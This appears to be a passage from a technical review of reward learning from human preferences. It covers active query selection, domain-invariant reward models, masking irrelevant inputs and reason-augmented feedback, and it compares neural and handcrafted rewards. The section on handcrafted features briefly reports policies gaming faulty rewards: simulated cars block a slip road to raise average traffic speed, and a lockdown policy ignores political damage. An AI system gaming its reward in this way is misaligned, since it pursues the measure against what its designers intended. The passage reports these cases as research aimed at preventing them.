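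IMPEC uses people's answers to rank trajectories in a chain. It chooses each new trajectory by how much its place in the chain should reveal about the reward. Placing a new trajectory among 63 others takes about six answers, which imply how it compares with all 63.

On a water-glass task with lava to avoid, the average return was 17.7 with IMPEC and 8.7 with ordinary preference learning. IMPEC had the highest average return on five of the six tasks, but each task had only five runs, and Chen and colleagues call the statistical evidence "not particularly strong". Choosing individual comparisons by information gain or volume removal was often no better than ordinary preference learning, which makes it doubtful that a good selection rule alone will uncover a spurious feature.

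Recordings from a new setting can help train a reward model even if nobody has compared them. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) tests DIAL, a method that uses such recordings, on picking the odd one out of five foods. When the other four foods in every training example are fruits, the rule "not a fruit" always gives the right answer in training. An ordinary reward model often did no better than chance on other kinds of food, while DIAL, which also received unlabelled examples of those foods, learned the intended rule.

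### Telling the network what matters

Another remedy is to reduce the network's reliance on irrelevant inputs. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, give a language model an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and ask which of 19 numbers describing the scene matter. The program could set the others to zero, but then one wrong judgement would remove something the reward needs. It instead adds a penalty during training:

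Σ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|

Here mⱼ is 1 if the language model marked input j as relevant and 0 otherwise, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state s with random noise added to input j. The penalty grows when an input marked irrelevant changes the reward, but strong evidence in the data can outweigh it.

A method that used the instructions without masks needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to do as well. Setting inputs to zero worked with correct masks but did badly with the language model's masks. On data from a real robot arm, the penalty reduced regret by 45% with the language model's masks and by 59% with correct ones. Hwang and colleagues used demonstrations, but the same penalty could be added to a loss for comparisons. The penalty wouldn't fix the feeding robot, because the spoon's position relative to the mouth is relevant.

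Stated reasons can help in a similar way, as can similarity questions. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* includes a version of its cube test with camera images. In training, the robot should pick up the larger cube, which is always red. When the colours were swapped, a reward trained on that task alone predicted only 17% of choices correctly, far worse than guessing, because it had learned to favour red. Training on four tasks, two of which had a blue larger cube, raised this to 53% without reasons, and adding reasons raised it to 96%.

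More comparisons helped mainly when they came with reasons. In the version without images, doubling them to 2,000 per task raised accuracy on the swapped colours from 82% to 91% with reasons, but only marginally without.

### Handcrafted features also go wrong

In defence of neural rewards, handcrafted features can also produce wrong rewards by leaving things out. The four faulty rewards that PBRR repaired are examples. One was the average speed of motorway traffic, and the cars maximised it by blocking a slip road so that no others could join. Another left out the political damage caused by lockdowns, and the resulting policy kept strict rules in place when few people were infected.

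Leaving a relevant feature out of a reward can also make it put weight on an irrelevant one. When the reward leaves out who passes first, it puts weight on speed instead. When Tien and colleagues hid the food from their network, it put more weight on a joint angle that had nothing to do with feeding. A short list of features reduces the number of possible wrong explanations but doesn't rule them all out.

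The feeding error isn't specific to neural networks. A linear reward on raw positions couldn't represent the right answer at all, because the absolute distance, unlike the signed distance, isn't a linear function of the spoon's position. A designer can prevent this error by writing the formula for absolute distance. On the scratching task, the reward network failed even with more data, a larger network, perfect labels and no irrelevant inputs. Results improved greatly when the researchers added one handcrafted input that recorded whether the robot had just made a proper scratching motion.

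Handcrafted formulas can also limit how much a policy gains from extreme behaviour. The car's speed feature is highest at v = 1, so if its weight is positive, driving at ten times that speed lowers this part of the score. The spinning arm's reward had no such peak. The tanh function in Katz and colleagues' learned feature limits the feature's size, though the maximum can still be in the wrong place.

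The main advantage of a flexible model is that people's answers can correct it, as long as some of the questions cover cases where the spurious correlation doesn't hold. For a robot that does one well-understood task, I expect a designer's formulas to be safer. Where people care about things that designers can't list, the flexible model is worth the extra risk only if someone keeps checking the behaviour it produces.

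Outside a simulator, the true reward is unavailable, but a designer can compare the robot's optimised behaviour with a demonstration that the person considers good. If the learned reward gives the robot's behaviour a much higher score but the person prefers the demonstration, the reward is wrong, even if it predicts held-out choices accurately.
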